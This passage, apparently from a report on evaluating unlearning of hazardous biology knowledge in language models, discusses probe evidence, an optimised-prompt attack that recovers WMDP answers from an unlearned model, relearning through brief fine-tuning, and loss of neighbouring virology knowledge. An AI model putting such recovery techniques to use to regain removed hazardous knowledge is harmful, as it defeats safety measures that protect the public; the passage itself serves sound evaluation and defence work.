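If a probe succeeds on 60% of the facts a model has and 20% of those it has never seen, a success triples the odds that the knowledge is there. For the soft tokens, the ratio of these two rates is about one, so a success is not evidence either way. An evaluator can estimate the second rate only by running the probe on a model that never had the knowledge, which is another use for models trained on filtered data.

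Prompts made of ordinary words can have the same problem. Feng and colleagues considered a published attack that puts the same 100 optimised tokens in front of every question and gets an unlearned model to answer about 55% of WMDP's biology questions. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the prompt can hold 100 × log₂(32,000), or about 1,500 bits. The answers to 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions take up about 1,430 bits, at two bits each. The prompt has room for the answers, though this doesn't show that it contained them.

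To show that a prompt could leak knowledge into a model, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test until it had memorised the answers, then used it to find a prompt. Giving that prompt to an ordinary copy of the model raised its accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. This case was extreme because a real auditor wouldn't start from a model that had memorised the test. But the published attack uses the original model as a guide, and that model knows the material, so some of it could leak through the prompt. Feng and colleagues suggest that evaluators state a limit on how much information a test may put into the model, and report results in several answer formats.

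By that standard, some failures of unlearning are still clear. Feng and colleagues cite a model whose accuracy on WMDP biology fell from 64.4% to 29.9% after RMU, then rose to 62.4% after brief training on a handful of examples from the retain set. A few harmless examples can't contain the answers to 400 other questions, so the model must already have had most of those answers.

Smaller recoveries are harder to judge. Sondej and Yang found evidence that better guessing explained some of the gain on cybersecurity questions, but they compared only 21 questions with seven, so a false alarm is possible but not established.

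### Damage to neighbouring science

An evaluation also has to show what the model lost by accident, and broad averages show this poorly. RMU removed almost everything Zephyr-7B knew about ordinary virology, but virology is only one of MMLU's 57 subjects. If all subjects counted equally, the loss would lower the average by less than half a point.

Unlearning is most likely to damage a model's knowledge of the subjects closest to the target, since they share the most weights and texts with it. Vaccine researchers and doctors would also use those subjects. A developer therefore needs separate scores for virology, immunology and everyday laboratory methods, with enough questions in each to detect a small loss. With 150 questions, chance alone can easily move a score by four points, which could hide a real loss of that size.

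Some of the useful knowledge lost in unlearning may be knowledge the method was meant to remove. WMDP's biology section includes questions on viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues included them as an emerging risk while acknowledging their value for gene therapy. A method that reduced a model's accuracy on the whole section to chance would count as a complete success on WMDP, but it would make the model less useful to a gene therapist.

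SecureBio has some tests that could contribute to a better measure. Its BioTIER set of 542 prompts separates topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict for everyone, topics for verified researchers, and nearby biology that should be open to all. But BioTIER measures whether a model answers, and a model that had lost its knowledge might answer every harmless prompt incorrectly. SecureBio's knowledge tests grade whether answers are correct. One covers dangerous pathogens and another covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, and SecureBio modelled both on its virology test. If removal lowered a capable model's score on the pathogen test and left its score on the methods test unchanged, that would be much better evidence of a clean separation than a low WMDP score with a steady MMLU average.
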